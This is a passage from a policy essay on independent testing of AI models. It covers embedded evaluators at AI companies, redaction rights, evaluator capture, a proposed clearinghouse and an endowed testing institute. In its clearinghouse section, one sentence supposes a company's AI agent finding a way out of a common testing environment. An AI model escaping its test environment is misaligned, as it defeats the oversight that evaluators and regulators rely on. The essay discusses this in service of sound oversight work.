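Organisations outside government can also do the testing. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI followed with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

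Evaluators with this access can be very credible. Someone working inside the company for months can ask engineers why they changed a test, watch a problem develop, and notice when an official summary leaves something out. A government tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks can do none of that. METR and Apollo Research also employ people with years of experience testing AI agents, whom a ministry would struggle to hire.

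Anthropic compared METR's staff to the bank examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't remove them. They also work for the regulator, which can restrict the bank's business. METR has only what Anthropic granted it. But METR has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are mostly secret.

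In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. Beim found that they were too deferential to the banks they supervised. One employee said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of an assignment starting. Evaluators who depend on an AI company's permission are under more pressure than those examiners, who had the law behind them. However, being too lenient would put the evaluators' reputation at risk, and other outside researchers would notice.

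The evaluators' reports will probably be more relevant to developers and researchers than to regulators. The company agrees the scope, so a financial regulator worried about bank fraud cannot add that to the tests. Legitimacy is the weakest of the three because the company chooses the evaluators. Assessors can also have financial ties to a developer's rivals. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a start-up whose investors included Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. That doesn't make its work unreliable, but OpenAI's critics and competitors could each find a reason to discount it.

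The effect of redaction rights depends on how companies use them. Removing a recipe for a nerve agent protects the public, but removing a score because the model is unreleased, and therefore confidential, could defeat the report's purpose. A three-month delay may last until the company has replaced the model. Evaluators could say how many passages a company removed and give a general reason for each. Better still, a public agency could read the uncut version and say whether the cuts were fair. It would need clearance and a few expert readers, but far fewer people than repeating the tests would require.

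### A clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse. Clearinghouses collect findings from many sources and pass on the sound ones, so they don't need to test everything themselves. The US Department of Education has run one, the What Works Clearinghouse, since 2002. It grades studies of teaching methods against published standards, so a school board can see whether a reading programme is backed by a good randomised trial or by little evidence.

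For AI, such a body could compare a developer's own tests, a METR report and a result from UK AISI, and say which of them measured the same thing. This would help regulators, who often face several figures that seem to contradict one another and lack the staff to find out why. A clearinghouse could also circulate warnings among companies, which United Airlines failed to do in 1974. If one company's agent found a way out of a common testing environment, rivals could fix the flaw within days.

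A clearinghouse's credibility would rest on its grading rules and on whether it applied them equally to everyone's work. It could provide more relevant evidence than any single tester, since it could answer a regulator's question from whatever evidence existed. But it couldn't grade studies that companies never sent. If contributions were voluntary, it would collect mostly flattering results and then give them an official-looking grade. The published drug literature has had this problem because companies often left disappointing trials unpublished. A legal duty to submit every safety test of a released model would fix much of this, but a regulator would have to enforce it.

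The intermediary's legitimacy would depend on who ran it. Foreign regulators would worry if an American government office did, and nearly everyone else would worry if an industry association did. It would also need steady funding. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled contracts that supported the education clearinghouse, although nobody had accused it of bad grading.

### An endowed institute

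Another proposal is to give the work to an institute funded by the returns on an endowment. No minister could then cut its budget after an awkward report, and no developer could threaten to stop paying. The endowment would have to be large, because foundations and universities can usually spend only about 4% of an endowment each year without shrinking it. At that rate, an institute would need about £1.65 billion to match UK AISI's £66 million a year, or $250 million to match the US centre's $10 million.

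An endowment would help the institute's credibility mainly by letting it offer long careers, which the US centre can't promise. Researchers could spend three years defining a good test for uplift without having to show a minister early results. But the same independence could make the institute's work less relevant. Its staff might study what interests them, and regulators would find it harder to get an urgent question answered. The Health Effects Institute had this trouble even with a regulator paying half its costs.

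An endowed institute starts with an advantage in legitimacy, but an independent budget doesn't guarantee independent appointments. The Smithsonian Institution began in 1846 with a private bequest, but it now gets most of its money from the federal government, and in 2025 the White House began reviewing its exhibitions. An AI institute would need a board that no single government or company could fill, and rules that kept it from falling back on yearly grants when its endowment's returns fell short.

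It would still need access to models. Without legal powers, it would have to negotiate with developers, as METR does, though it could refuse bad terms. Under a law like Australia's, a government could instead name it as one of the independent evaluators that companies must give access to their models. The regulator and developers would then share a tester that didn't work for the regulator's ministers or depend on the developers' rivals.

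The people best able to give £1.65 billion for AI safety include the founders and early investors of AI companies, whose wealth is mostly in those companies' shares. If they gave shares and the institute kept them, a damaging report on one developer could shrink the institute's endowment. Even a stock-market index fund would leave it with large holdings in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The institute could avoid most of this problem by selling donated shares at once and excluding AI companies from its investments, though its returns would be lower if the boom continued.
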